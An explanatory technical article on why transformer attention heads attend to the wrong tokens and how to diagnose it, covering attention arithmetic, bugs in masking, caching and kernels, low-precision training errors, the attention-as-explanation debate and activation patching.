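# Causes of incorrect attention in transformers and how to diagnose them

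## How an attention head chooses tokens, and what it means for the choice to be incorrect

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and predicts the next one. To do this, it has to combine information from different places in the text, and its attention heads carry that information between tokens. At every token, a head computes how much to read from that token and from each earlier one. Sometimes a head reads most from the wrong token, and the model copies the wrong name or picks the wrong option in a multiple-choice question. Diagnosing such an error means finding out whether attention caused it, which heads were responsible, and why they read where they did.

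"Read", "choose" and "look for" are the field's shorthand for arithmetic on vectors, and the arithmetic is short enough to write out in full.

### From tokens to a prediction

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the transformer for machine translation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrote the transformer's equations in a form that makes single heads easier to study, and much of the work on diagnosis uses that paper's vocabulary.

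The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the original 2017 transformer's base model and tens of thousands in some large models. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The model alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An MLP layer applies the same function to each position separately, so it can't move information between positions. An attention layer can, using several heads that run in parallel. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one number for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

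By the middle of the network, the vector at the word "Paris" holds much more than the word itself. Earlier layers may have added that Paris is a capital, or that it answers the question at the top of the page. Researchers call a direction in the residual stream a feature if it represents such a property. Heads respond to features, so it is often hard to tell from the words alone why a head attended to a particular token.

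### Scores, weights and output

Each head has four matrices of learned parameters, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. From the residual stream $x_i$ at position $i$ it computes three shorter vectors:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The query $q_i$ stands for what the position looks for, the key $k_i$ for what it offers for matching, and the value $v_i$ for what the head copies if it reads from there. The attention score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$, divided by the square root of their length $d_k$:

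$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Vaswani and colleagues added the divisor because dot products grow with the length of the vectors. If the components are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the product has variance $d_k$. They suspected that very large scores would leave the next step, softmax, with extremely small gradients, and a model learns by means of gradients. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

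$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The sum stops at position $i$. A mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero, so the model cannot read text that it has yet to predict. The weights for one query sum to 1. (Some papers call these weights "scores", which invites confusion.) The head then mixes the values in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the residual stream at $i$:

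$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect only the attention weights, which determine where a head reads, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect only what it writes as a result. Elhage and colleagues call these pairs the QK circuit and the OV circuit. In terms of the residual stream, the attention score is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j / \sqrt{d_k}$. Because the score is linear in each of $x_i$ and $x_j$, researchers can split it into contributions from pairs of features. However, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that rotary position embeddings, which are common in current models, change the matrices according to the tokens' positions, so a score can also depend on positional information that the residual stream does not contain.

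Examining the QK and OV circuits separately helps a diagnostician avoid blaming the wrong one. Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer models that raise the probability of "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but also of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Such a head correctly attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", but in both places it raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The output is therefore partly wrong even though the choice of token is right, because a single head of this kind cannot represent how three words depend on one another. Elhage and colleagues called such cases bugs, though "in some sense trivial" ones, and presented them as an early demonstration that interpretability could explain a model's failures.

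### A worked example

Suppose a head at the end of a prompt can read four tokens, and the first holds the information needed for the answer.

| Token | Score | Weight | Score after the change | Weight after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (right) | 4 | 0.81 | 4 | 0.26 |
| Second | 2 | 0.11 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Third | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.01 |

With scores of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 2.7, and dividing each by their total gives the first column of weights. If the second token's score then rises from 2 to 5, the head reads mostly from that token, although the correct token's score has not changed. Anyone who inspected only the correct token would see its weight fall from 0.81 to 0.26 and might look for damage to its key, even though the key is undamaged.

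The ratio of two tokens' weights depends only on the difference between their scores. If the first token's score is 2 higher than the second's, its weight is about 7.4 times as large. If its score is 1 lower, its weight is about 0.37 times the second's. Adding the same amount to all four scores would leave the weights unchanged.

How this affects the answer depends on the values. Suppose full attention to the first token would add 2 to the logit difference (the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's), full attention to the second would subtract 2, and attention to the other two would have no effect. The head's contribution then falls from about +1.4 to about −0.9. The model may now give the wrong answer, or the other heads and the MLP layers may contribute enough to keep the logit difference positive.

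### Three meanings of "incorrect"

People who report incorrect attention can mean quite different things by it.

The clearest case is an implementation fault, where the computation departs from its specification. *Why Attention Fails* (Jahan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) collected 555 faults from 96 software projects. One was in BERT, an older language model. With a certain setting for relative positions, and with caching on so that the program reused keys and values from text it had already processed, the code failed to update the positions of newly added tokens. This made the attention weights wrong, but the program gave no error or warning. One can identify such a fault by comparing the computed values with the formulas or with the output of a trusted implementation. The model's answer doesn't show whether there is a fault, because it can be right despite a bug or wrong without one.

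In a causal fault, the code works correctly, but the attention weights cause a wrong output that different weights would have avoided. The task determines whether the output is wrong. Inspecting the weights cannot show that they caused the error, so someone has to change them, hold the rest of the run fixed as far as possible, and see whether the answer changes. The search for responsible heads depends on this meaning of "incorrect", as does any explanation of why a head scored the wrong token highly.

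A wrong answer alone does not show that attention caused the error. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) covers five small models that miscount repeated words. One possible explanation was that identical tokens make attention collapse onto a few positions. The paper rules this out, because the entropy of attention over the word list, which measures its spread, was almost the same where the models failed as where they succeeded. In the smallest Llama model, for example, it was 2.17 for failures and 2.13 for successes. Individual heads could still be at fault, since entropy doesn't measure which tokens a head attends to, and an average over all layers could hide one abnormal head. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) tested individual heads for another kind of error, a single wrong plus or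 minus sign in an otherwise sound calculation. In five models, they traced the wrong sign mainly to late MLP layers, and when they removed attention heads one at a time, no single head accounted for it.

Some attention only looks wrong to a person. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that, at "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", put an attention weight of 0.87 on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had read the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambia features at the position of that "a". The later head tends to link a place with something that does not belong with it, and Ivory Coast did not fit a text about Zambia. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the weight mostly stayed well above 0.08, but the median was only 0.27.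 The Zambia features therefore explain part of the original 0.87, and something particular to Ivory Coast must explain the rest.

Odd-looking attention of this sort is only a reason to investigate. In the counting experiments, the token that marks the beginning of the text, a typical attention sink, received the largest weight at every layer in both successful and failed runs. It is just as easy to trust a pattern wrongly because it looks right. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers altered attention patterns drastically and the predictions stayed the same. A pattern can be plausible, matching what a reader expects, without being faithful to what produced the answer. Inspecting attention maps can show whether a pattern is plausible, but only an intervention can establish that it caused an error.

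### Where in the chain a cause may lie

Between the making of a model and its wrong answer lies a chain of steps:

training → learned parameters → features written by earlier layers → scores → softmax → head output → answer

A fault can enter at any link in this chain. Training may reward a shortcut. The parameters may tie together things that should be separate, as with "keep in bay". An earlier layer may write a misleading feature at some position, or write the right one too late for the head to use. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) studies this link, examining the low-dimensional features that components write into tokens and that heads then use to determine where to read. The right token may score well but another may score slightly higher, and softmax turns that small lead into a large share of the attention. A head may also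 read the right token while its OV circuit writes the wrong thing, or it may write the right thing only for a later layer to override it. The chain then repeats, because whatever a head writes becomes part of what later heads read.

Competing explanations for a failure often place its cause at different steps, which makes them testable. A preliminary study in Anthropic's research notes, *Circuits Updates* (2025), examined a model that answered two-option questions correctly but often chose the wrong option when a statement of harmful intent came first. The model might no longer have represented the right answer as right, which would place the cause in the features. Alternatively, the heads might have started attending to the wrong option, or they might still have attended to the right one while something downstream reversed the choice. The researchers found that an internal "correct answer"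 feature still mostly favoured the right option, but the heads that normally attend to that option had often shifted to the other one. The error appeared in the attention scores and originated in the features that determine them. A refusal feature on the query side was lowering scores through harm-related features on the key side.

The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, did not show the behaviour. The researchers do not know whether assistant training created the mechanism or put an existing one to new use. A causal fault is always relative to some standard, which here is the question's answer key. By another standard, withholding help from a person who announces harmful intent might not be a fault.

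### A cause is relative to a contrast

The question "Why did the head read the second token?" is incomplete because it doesn't say what the head might have done instead. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on philosophy and psychology, holds that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else, even when they don't name the alternative. This alternative is called the foil, and changing it changes the answer. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) gives the example of a hiring decision. If X and Y both have a good degree, the degree can help explain why the firm hired X rather than nobody, but not why it hired X rather than Y.

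This point applies to attention weights themselves, not only to how we describe them, because softmax sets each weight by comparing a token's score with the others. In the four-token example, we can ask why the second token scored higher than the first in the faulty run. The answer must explain everything that made one score 5 and the other 4. We can also ask why the second token scored higher than the first in this run but not in the earlier one. Then we only need to explain why its score rose from 2 to 5, and can ignore anything that contributed equally to both runs. This is why it is useful to have a matched pair, which is two inputs that differ in one respect, where the model handles one correctly and the other incorrectly.

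Kamath and colleagues examine how a model chooses which token to attend to when it completes "Aunt" with "Sally" because Sally is the aunt mentioned earlier. They write that saying the model attended to "Sally" is not a useful explanation, because it doesn't explain why the model attended there and not to some other token. They admit that their method, which breaks down each position's score separately, does not yet automatically identify which effects kept the model from attending to the competing tokens.

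The output token also needs an alternative to compare it with. Agarwal and colleagues measure the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign. The alternative is obvious when there are only two signs, but it seldom is in free text. For those cases, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes finding the first token that makes the answer go wrong, then choosing a contrast token to compare it with. Choosing a different contrast token can change the suspected causes of the error.

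### Correction, localisation and explanation

Several changes can correct the output in the four-token example. Lowering the second token's score from 5 back to 2 restores the original weights. Raising the first token's score from 4 to 7 nearly restores them, giving the right token a weight of 0.88, even though its score was never wrong. Deleting the head might also correct the output, if the other components favour the right answer. Only the first change reverses what went wrong, so a successful repair is weak evidence about the cause.

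A localisation identifies the faulty components. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) reports a correction and a localisation in one step. On multi-step reasoning questions, removing a single head at the critical position could turn a wrong prediction into a right one without changing correct predictions. This shows that the head did harm at that position, but not why, or whether it read the wrong token or read the right token and then wrote the wrong information.

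Finding where an error arises does not guarantee that it can be repaired. When Agarwal and colleagues subtracted a "sign direction" from the residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B, they reversed 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in held-out integration problems. The same intervention reversed almost none in Phi-4, although they had located the sign-writing layers equally well, because about 15 layers wrote the sign redundantly. Redundancy also undermines localisation, because a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

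An explanation must show why the components behaved as they did rather than in a specified other way. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. If removing a head changes the answer, the head is causally relevant, but the change is consistent with several accounts of what the head does. Later components may also partly compensate for the loss, which makes the head's effect harder to measure. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state the operation they think the component performs and derive from it which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone. For the second token in the example, researchers would name the feature that added 3 to its score and predict that removing this feature, but not another of equal size, returns the score to 2. Even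 then, a different account might predict the same numbers. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether the field's usual criteria identify only one explanation for a given behaviour, which researchers have tended to take for granted.

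## Ruling out faults in code and numerical precision

Checking the code comes before studying any heads, because a bug can produce the same attention pattern as something the model learned. If a head puts weight on padding, the filler tokens that bring a batch of texts to equal length, the model may have learned to do this or the program may have failed to mask the padding. A head that ignores word order may have learned to do so, or it may be receiving the wrong position numbers. Someone who skipped this check could find the responsible head and explain its scores in detail when a one-line change to the mask would have fixed the problem. Code also has a specification, so each test has a known right answer, which is rarely true later in a diagnosis.

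### What goes wrong in attention code

The 555 faults that Jahan and colleagues collected suggest which bugs to expect. They searched GitHub issues, Hugging Face forums and Stack Overflow for posts from 2021 to 2024 containing words such as "attention" and "transformer". They accepted only closed GitHub issues, Stack Overflow questions with an accepted answer and a score of at least 5, and forum threads with at least two replies. This gave them 861 reports, of which 555 remained after they removed duplicates, irrelevant posts and reports with too little technical detail. Two of the researchers then labelled each fault with the component involved, the symptom and the root cause. Their Cohen's kappa was between 0.85 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

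Just over half of the faults, 292, did not fit existing taxonomies of bugs in neural networks. The researchers sorted these into seven categories.

| Category | Share of the 292 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 25% | The program applies the mask after softmax instead of before it |
| Query, key and value projections, and the split into heads | 21.9% | The dimensions of queries and keys do not match |
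| Kernels | 18.5% | An optimised kernel does not support the hardware or the input |
| Score computation | 13.0% | The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is missing |
| Positional encoding | 11.6% | A token has an outdated position index |
| Key-value cache | 7.9% | The program reuses keys and values that are out of date |
| Choice of attention variant | 2.1% | A default setting switches off the intended type of attention |

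A single bug can involve the attention mask, the cache and the kernel, which is the low-level routine that carries out the attention computation on a particular type of chip. In January 2025, developers fixed such a bug in the way the Transformers library cut the attention mask to length for the Gemma 2 model (GitHub, 2025). The kernel involved was FlashAttention-2, which computes attention block by block to save memory. One reviewer had suggested that checking the mask's shape might be the user's job.

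Of the 292 faults, 63.8% had explicit symptoms, such as a crash or an error message. Another 21.9% were silent, meaning the program produced wrong output without warning, and 14.2% were latent, appearing only after long operation or under rare conditions. The silent and latent faults, about 105 in all, matter here because, unlike crashes, they can be mistaken for learned behaviour. Their true share is probably higher, since the sample contains only bugs that people noticed and reported, and mostly ones they resolved, while silent bugs are the hardest to notice.

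### Four rules of thumb and what they miss

Jahan and colleagues derived four diagnostic rules from symptoms and causes that often occurred together. In the table below, support is the share of the 292 faults that show the rule's pattern. Confidence is the share of faults with that pattern that belonged to the suspected category, and recall is the share of that category's faults that show the pattern.

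| Pattern | Suspect | Support | Confidence | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values have mismatched dimensions or number formats, or contain invalid numbers | Projections | 9.2% | 93% | 42.2% |
| Attention weights have an entropy below 0.1 or do not sum to 1, or a position index is out of range | Masking | 8.6% | 91% | 34.2% |
| The mask has the wrong shape, contains invalid numbers or leaves padding exposed | Masking | 6.8% | 87% | 27.4% |
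| The text exceeds the kernel's maximum length or the available memory | Kernels | 5.1% | 90% | 27.8% |

The support figures in the paper's text (10.0%, 8.6%, 9.6% and 4.8%) differ from those in its table. The text's figures add up to 33.0%, the share of faults that the rules supposedly explain, while the table's figures correspond to 87 faults, or 29.8%. By either count, the rules leave about two-thirds of the faults unexplained. None of the rules points to score computation, positional encoding, the cache or the choice of variant, which together account for more than a third of the sample. Many of the faults the rules match, such as mismatched dimensions, would stop the program anyway.

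The high confidence figures should also be treated with some caution, because the researchers tested the rules on the same faults they had derived them from. They did not test the rules on healthy programs, so the false alarm rate is unknown. The entropy rule also seems to be backwards. Jahan and colleagues describe it as detecting uniform attention, but uniform weights have the highest possible entropy, about 1.39 for four tokens. An entropy below 0.1 means that nearly all the weight is on one token, which can be normal.

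### A cache bug that all four rules miss

A fault in code can make attention weights wrong without causing an error, as happened when BERT used cached keys with relative positions. A language model generates text one token at a time, and with the cache on, the program computes a query only for the newest token. In this version of BERT, each attention score includes a learned term for the distance between the two tokens. For the fourth token in a text, the distances to the four available tokens, including itself, should be 3, 2, 1 and 0. However, the program counted positions within the input it had just received, which was a single token. The only distance it ever computed was 0, according to a copy of the bug report in Lightrun's *BertLMHeadModel (w/ relative position embedding) does not work correctly*.

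The program then used the term for distance 0 with every key. This added the same amount to every score, which does not change the attention weights. At each new token, the head therefore had no information about how far away the other tokens were. Anyone inspecting the head could easily have blamed this on training.

The user who reported the bug showed it on a tiny untrained model. One head's attention weights were 0.2455, 0.2530, 0.2558 and 0.2457 without the cache, and 0.2452, 0.2532, 0.2548 and 0.2468 with it. Both sets sum to 1, and the generated text was the same, although the user reported that a trained model generated different text with the cache on. A maintainer, Arthur Zucker, then tried a trained model and found a much larger difference, with one logit at −0.98 without the cache and −4.68 with it. He did not consider the bug a major issue, but he thought it could affect training.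 With the proposed fix, the printed logits agreed to four decimal places. He also said a test should have caught the error when the model first joined the library.

### Testing an implementation

The following tests check for silent faults of this kind. They work best with dropout (the random zeroing of values during training) switched off, and in FP32, the standard 32-bit number format, to keep rounding differences small.

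1. Replace a token near the end of a text and compare the outputs at all earlier positions. In a model that reads only backwards, they should stay the same up to rounding. If they change, the mask is letting the model read ahead.
2. Process the same text with and without the cache, for long enough that the cache has to grow. The logits should agree at every position, up to rounding. Compare logits and not just the generated text, which can stay the same even when the attention weights are wrong, as it did in the tiny BERT model. Then process an unrelated text and repeat the original one. If the result differs, keys or values have leaked between requests.
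3. Add padding on the left, with the mask set to exclude it. The outputs at the real tokens should stay the same up to rounding, and the padding should have a weight of zero. Any weight on the padding points to the mask. If the padding has no weight but the outputs still change, the program is probably counting it when it numbers positions. (Padding on the right is a weaker test, because the causal mask already hides it from the tokens before it.)
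4. Compare the optimised kernel with a plain implementation in FP32 or the 64-bit format FP64. The difference should be about as large as the kernel's rounding error and should shrink when the kernel uses a more precise format. If it doesn't shrink, the kernel is probably computing something else.
5. Check that the attention weights for each query are non-negative and sum to 1. In FP32, the sum should be within about a millionth of 1. Larger deviations are normal in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits.

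Some deviation is normal when comparing kernels. *Is Flash Attention Stable?* (2024) compared FlashAttention and plain attention, both in BF16, against plain attention in FP64 and found that FlashAttention deviated about ten times as much. The gap between the two grew with text length, so the test should use realistic lengths. It should also use queries, keys and values recorded from the model, since developers usually validate kernels on random inputs, as Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*.

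Summing the weights is the weakest of the five tests. The BERT bug passes it, and so would any fault that changes the scores before softmax. FlashAttention also never stores the full table of weights, so a tester has to recompute them with a plain implementation, and the recomputed weights may differ from the ones the kernel used.

One way to check a set of tests is to plant a fault and see whether they catch it. In *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) planted faults such as inverted masks, shifted position indices and stale caches in seven models and collected 5,556 labelled runs. They then trained a diagnostic tool, DEFault++, on measurements of each component during fine-tuning. It distinguished faulty runs from healthy ones with an F1 score of 0.826 to 0.909 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is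 1). In a trial with 21 developers, the tool raised the accuracy of their repairs from 57.1% to 83.3%. None of the seven models had more than 125 million parameters, so the tool's performance on large models is unknown.

All five tests can miss a wrong setting, because both versions being compared will share it. Jahan and colleagues' 2025 collection includes a default setting that turned off relative attention in DeBERTa, a variant of BERT, making it behave like ordinary BERT. Only a comparison with the original model's outputs would expose this. The tests also miss training updates applied to the wrong layers. The 2026 paper describes a function in the Diffusers library that merged the query, key and value projections into one layer but kept the old ones. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices, then attached them to the old projections, which no longer affected the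 output. The loss fell and no errors appeared, but fine-tuning did not change the model's behaviour.

### Rounding errors that change what a model learns

A kernel can compute the right outputs during training and still return wrong gradients because of rounding errors. Those gradients corrupt the model's parameters, and the finished model may have abnormal attention as a result. None of these tests will detect the problem, because every kernel correctly computes attention from the corrupted parameters.

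For over two years, users had reported that GPT-2 could train normally in BF16 with FlashAttention for several thousand steps before its loss suddenly exploded. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) reproduced the failure and used the same data in the same order for every experiment. Turning off FlashAttention's block-by-block processing made no difference. Using FlashAttention only in layer 2 still caused the explosion, and replacing it only in that layer prevented it. Computing the outputs of six of the layer's twelve heads in FP32 also restored stability. They traced the error to the multiplication of the unnormalised attention weights by the values.

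The program subtracts the largest score in each row before it takes exponentials, so every token that has the largest score gets an exponential of exactly 1. In the dimensions that Qiu and Yao examined, the values for the tied tokens were mostly negative, and rounding their sum to BF16 tended to make it slightly too negative. The backward pass uses this output to compute gradients, so the gradients were biased too. The errors had a similar structure across tokens and training steps, so they added up instead of cancelling, and the query weights grew until training collapsed. To test this explanation, Qiu and Yao changed the softmax so that no exponential could equal exactly 1, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic. GPT-2 then trained stably for 600,000 steps.

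Chen and colleagues describe a less obvious failure that is more likely to mislead a diagnostician. They trained a 450-million-parameter model with the newer FlashAttention-3. Training looked normal for 25 billion tokens. Then the gradients grew a thousandfold, and the loss ended 0.2 higher than in a matched run with FP32 attention, although no invalid numbers appeared. At 33.6 billion tokens, 99.4% of the rows of attention weights in layer 11 had more than 0.999 of their weight on a single key, compared with none in the FP32 run. Someone who had only the finished model might have mistaken this for an ordinary attention sink.

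To locate the error, the researchers froze the model and recomputed the backward pass of the two affected layers in FP32, keeping the forward pass bit-identical. The gradient norm fell more than a hundredfold, so almost all of the gradient had been rounding error. Fixing a known rounding problem in the softmax stopped the explosion. But on inputs recorded from the affected layers, the query gradients still had a median error of 219%, and the attention scores still became extreme.

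The remaining error came from rounding in a sum that should have been zero. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the gradients of one query's scores must sum to zero, and any component the keys share cancels out of the query's gradient. Rounding can break this cancellation. In an example with four keys, each key's first coordinate is 65,536, and the score gradients are 1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0. BF16 rounds the first gradient to 1, so the sum becomes −3/1024. Multiplying this by 65,536 and the scaling factor of 1/8 gives −24 for the first coordinate of the query's gradient, where the true value is 0.

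When Chen and colleagues restored the zero sum after rounding, the median error fell to 0.34%, the extreme attention did not develop, and the model reached the same loss as with FP32 attention. This version differed from the one with only the softmax repair just in the backward pass, which is good evidence that the gradient error was driving the scores up. The fix that Qiu and Yao released did not work in their setup, and training with it stalled within the first few billion tokens. Chen and colleagues tested only one model size and one type of chip, so their fix may not work in every other setup either.

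*Delta-Matching* (Tang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem when training in FP8, an 8-bit format. Rounding the forward and backward passes differently breaks the same zero sum, which sharpens some rows of attention weights and flattens others. The harm was modest in a model of 569 million parameters, but at 1.67 billion it raised the validation loss from 1.418 to 1.897. A correction that restored the zero sum brought the loss back to 1.416. When a model was extended to longer texts at a lower learning rate, a noticeable gap in training loss took about 19,000 steps to appear, so a short trial run would have missed it. *Backward-State Policy Is Part of the Learning Algorithm* (2026) also implicates the backward pass. The FP8 attention in Transformer Engine, a widely available library, failed in all three training runs of a 390-million-parameter model. Replacing only its backward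 pass with a BF16 version allowed all three to train.

Checking a model for this kind of damage requires access to its training run. A diagnostician can recompute the gradients of the suspect layers in FP32 at a saved checkpoint, or resume training with FP32 attention from a checkpoint saved before the trouble began and see whether the abnormal pattern still develops. Neither test is possible with only the finished parameters, so the diagnostician has to treat the pattern as part of what the model learned.

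## Finding out whether attention is responsible, and which heads

If the code passes its tests, the error comes from something the model learned. The fault may be in the attention heads or the MLP layers, and even GPT-2 small has 144 heads. Most people start with attention maps, which plot the attention weight from each token to every earlier one.

### What attention maps can show

Attention maps often show clear patterns. Early studies described by Kadem and Zheng found heads that link verbs to their objects ("baked" to "cake") and pronouns to the people they refer to ("her" to "lawyer"). If a map of a faulty run shows a head giving most of its weight to the wrong name, that head is worth testing, but the answer may not have depended on it. In the ablation experiments that Kadem and Zheng review, the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the ones that mattered most.

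Comparing attention maps from correct and faulty runs is more useful than inspecting one map. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) does this for a model that sometimes uses a word it was told not to use. Where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. On this measure, attention doesn't distinguish failures from successes. But these weights are averages over heads, and in a layer with 32 heads, one head could move 3% of its weight to another token and change the average by only 0.001.

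### The dispute over attention as explanation

Two papers from 2019 reached different conclusions about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied BiLSTMs, an older type of network that reads text word by word in both directions. The models then used a single attention layer to weigh the words.

They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output and the effect of deleting the word. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between weights and gradients was 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. On posts about hockey or baseball, it was about 0.1. Gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

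Next, they changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was", with practically the same prediction. One exception was a model that recognised diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. Changing its weights did change the output, probably because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis.

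Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained model would produce them. A binary classifier reduces a 179-token film review to a single number, which many different weightings can produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

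They proposed four tests of their own:

- They fixed all the weights at equal values. On news articles, the F1 score hardly changed (0.964 with learned attention, 0.960 without), so this dataset could not settle anything about attention. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They retrained the model with eight random seeds to see how much the weights vary anyway. For diabetes summaries labelled negative, they varied a lot, which made Jain and Wallace's alternative weights look less remarkable.
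- They gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the BiLSTM's weights.
- They trained a whole model to imitate the original's predictions while using different weights. It succeeded, though its weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found for single texts. On the diabetes task, weights from such a model gave the simpler network a score of only 0.503.

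The learned weights contain information about which words matter, but other weights can lead to the same prediction. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the imitation method failed to produce different weights for question answering and inference tasks, so this result may depend on how simple the output is.

Jain and Wallace's intervention is closer to the right test for diagnosing a single wrong answer. Changing the attention weights while holding the rest of the model fixed shows whether this answer depended on these weights. Whether another model could have learned different weights doesn't matter for this purpose. The results don't transfer directly to transformers, which have many attention layers. But Jain and Wallace suspected that the attention maps were misleading because each word's vector already contained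 information from other words, which is also true in a transformer's residual stream.

### Activation patching

Researchers usually test a component with activation patching. They run the model on two similar inputs, save the component's output from one run, and use it to replace the same component's output in the other. If the answer changes, the component carries information that differs between the inputs and affects the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method in detail.

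The procedure starts with a matched pair of inputs. In published research, the model usually answers both correctly, but the right answers differ. A standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", but changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes it "John". Diagnosing an error requires a pair in which the model gets one answer wrong, but the same method can be used as long as both runs compare the same two answer tokens. The inputs should also have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run corresponds to a position in the other.

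The difference between the two inputs determines which components the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" shows which components deal with the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation shows which ones deal with the language. The experiment will miss a component that behaves the same way in both runs, even if that behavior is wrong.

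The standard measure is the logit difference. Probabilities can mislead because they depend on the starting point: adding 2 to one logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. A component that raises the logits of all names equally also has no effect on the difference between two names, so the experiment ignores it. To compare results across pairs, researchers divide the change by the gap between the runs:

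$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{faulty}}}{LD_{\text{correct}} - LD_{\text{faulty}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the correct run and −2 in the faulty one, and copying a head's output from the correct run into the faulty run raises it to +1.5. The recovery is (1.5 + 2) / (3 + 2), or 70%. Because +1.5 is positive, the right answer now has a higher logit than the wrong one. Recovery can be negative or exceed 100%, and the figures for different heads need not add up to 100%. If the two runs have nearly the same logit difference, the denominator is close to zero and the result is unreliable.

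A patch can also score well by damaging the model. If it leaves the right and wrong answers with equal logits, the difference is 0, and the formula gives 2/5, or 40%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this and recommend checking the two logits separately. A real recovery should usually raise the right answer's logit, while damage may only lower the wrong answer's.

### From whole layers to weights and values

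It is best to start with large components. The researcher copies the output of each attention layer from the correct run into the faulty run, one layer at a time, and then does the same for each MLP layer. If patching an attention layer gives high recovery, the researcher patches its heads one by one, and then only the position where the responsible head reads.

Patching a late layer can give high recovery even if the error began much earlier, for example at layer 10 when the error began at layer 4. This is because the late layer's output in the correct run already reflects correct information from all the earlier layers. If an MLP layer gives high recovery, it may have made the error or only passed on an error from an earlier head. Patching the earlier attention layers helps to separate these cases. If one of them also gives high recovery, the MLP layer was probably passing on the error.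 If none does, even when the researcher patches several together, attention was probably right and the MLP layer probably made the error, as Agarwal and colleagues found for wrong plus and minus signs.

Once the search has narrowed to a single head, the researcher can patch its attention weights and its values separately. Copying only the weights from the correct run shows what the answer would have been if the head had attended to the right tokens but still used the faulty run's values. Copying only the values gives the head the correct run's information while keeping the faulty run's attention weights.

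The four-token example from the first section shows the difference. In the correct run, the head puts weights of 0.81 and 0.11 on the first two tokens, whose effects are +2 and −2, so it contributes about +1.4 to the logit difference. The table shows the head's contribution under three faults.

| Fault | No patch | Correct weights | Correct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights shift to 0.26 and 0.71 | −0.9 | +1.4 | −0.9 |
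| The first token's effect changes from +2 to −1 | −1.0 | −1.0 | +1.4 |
| Both of these happen | −1.7 | −1.0 | −0.9 |

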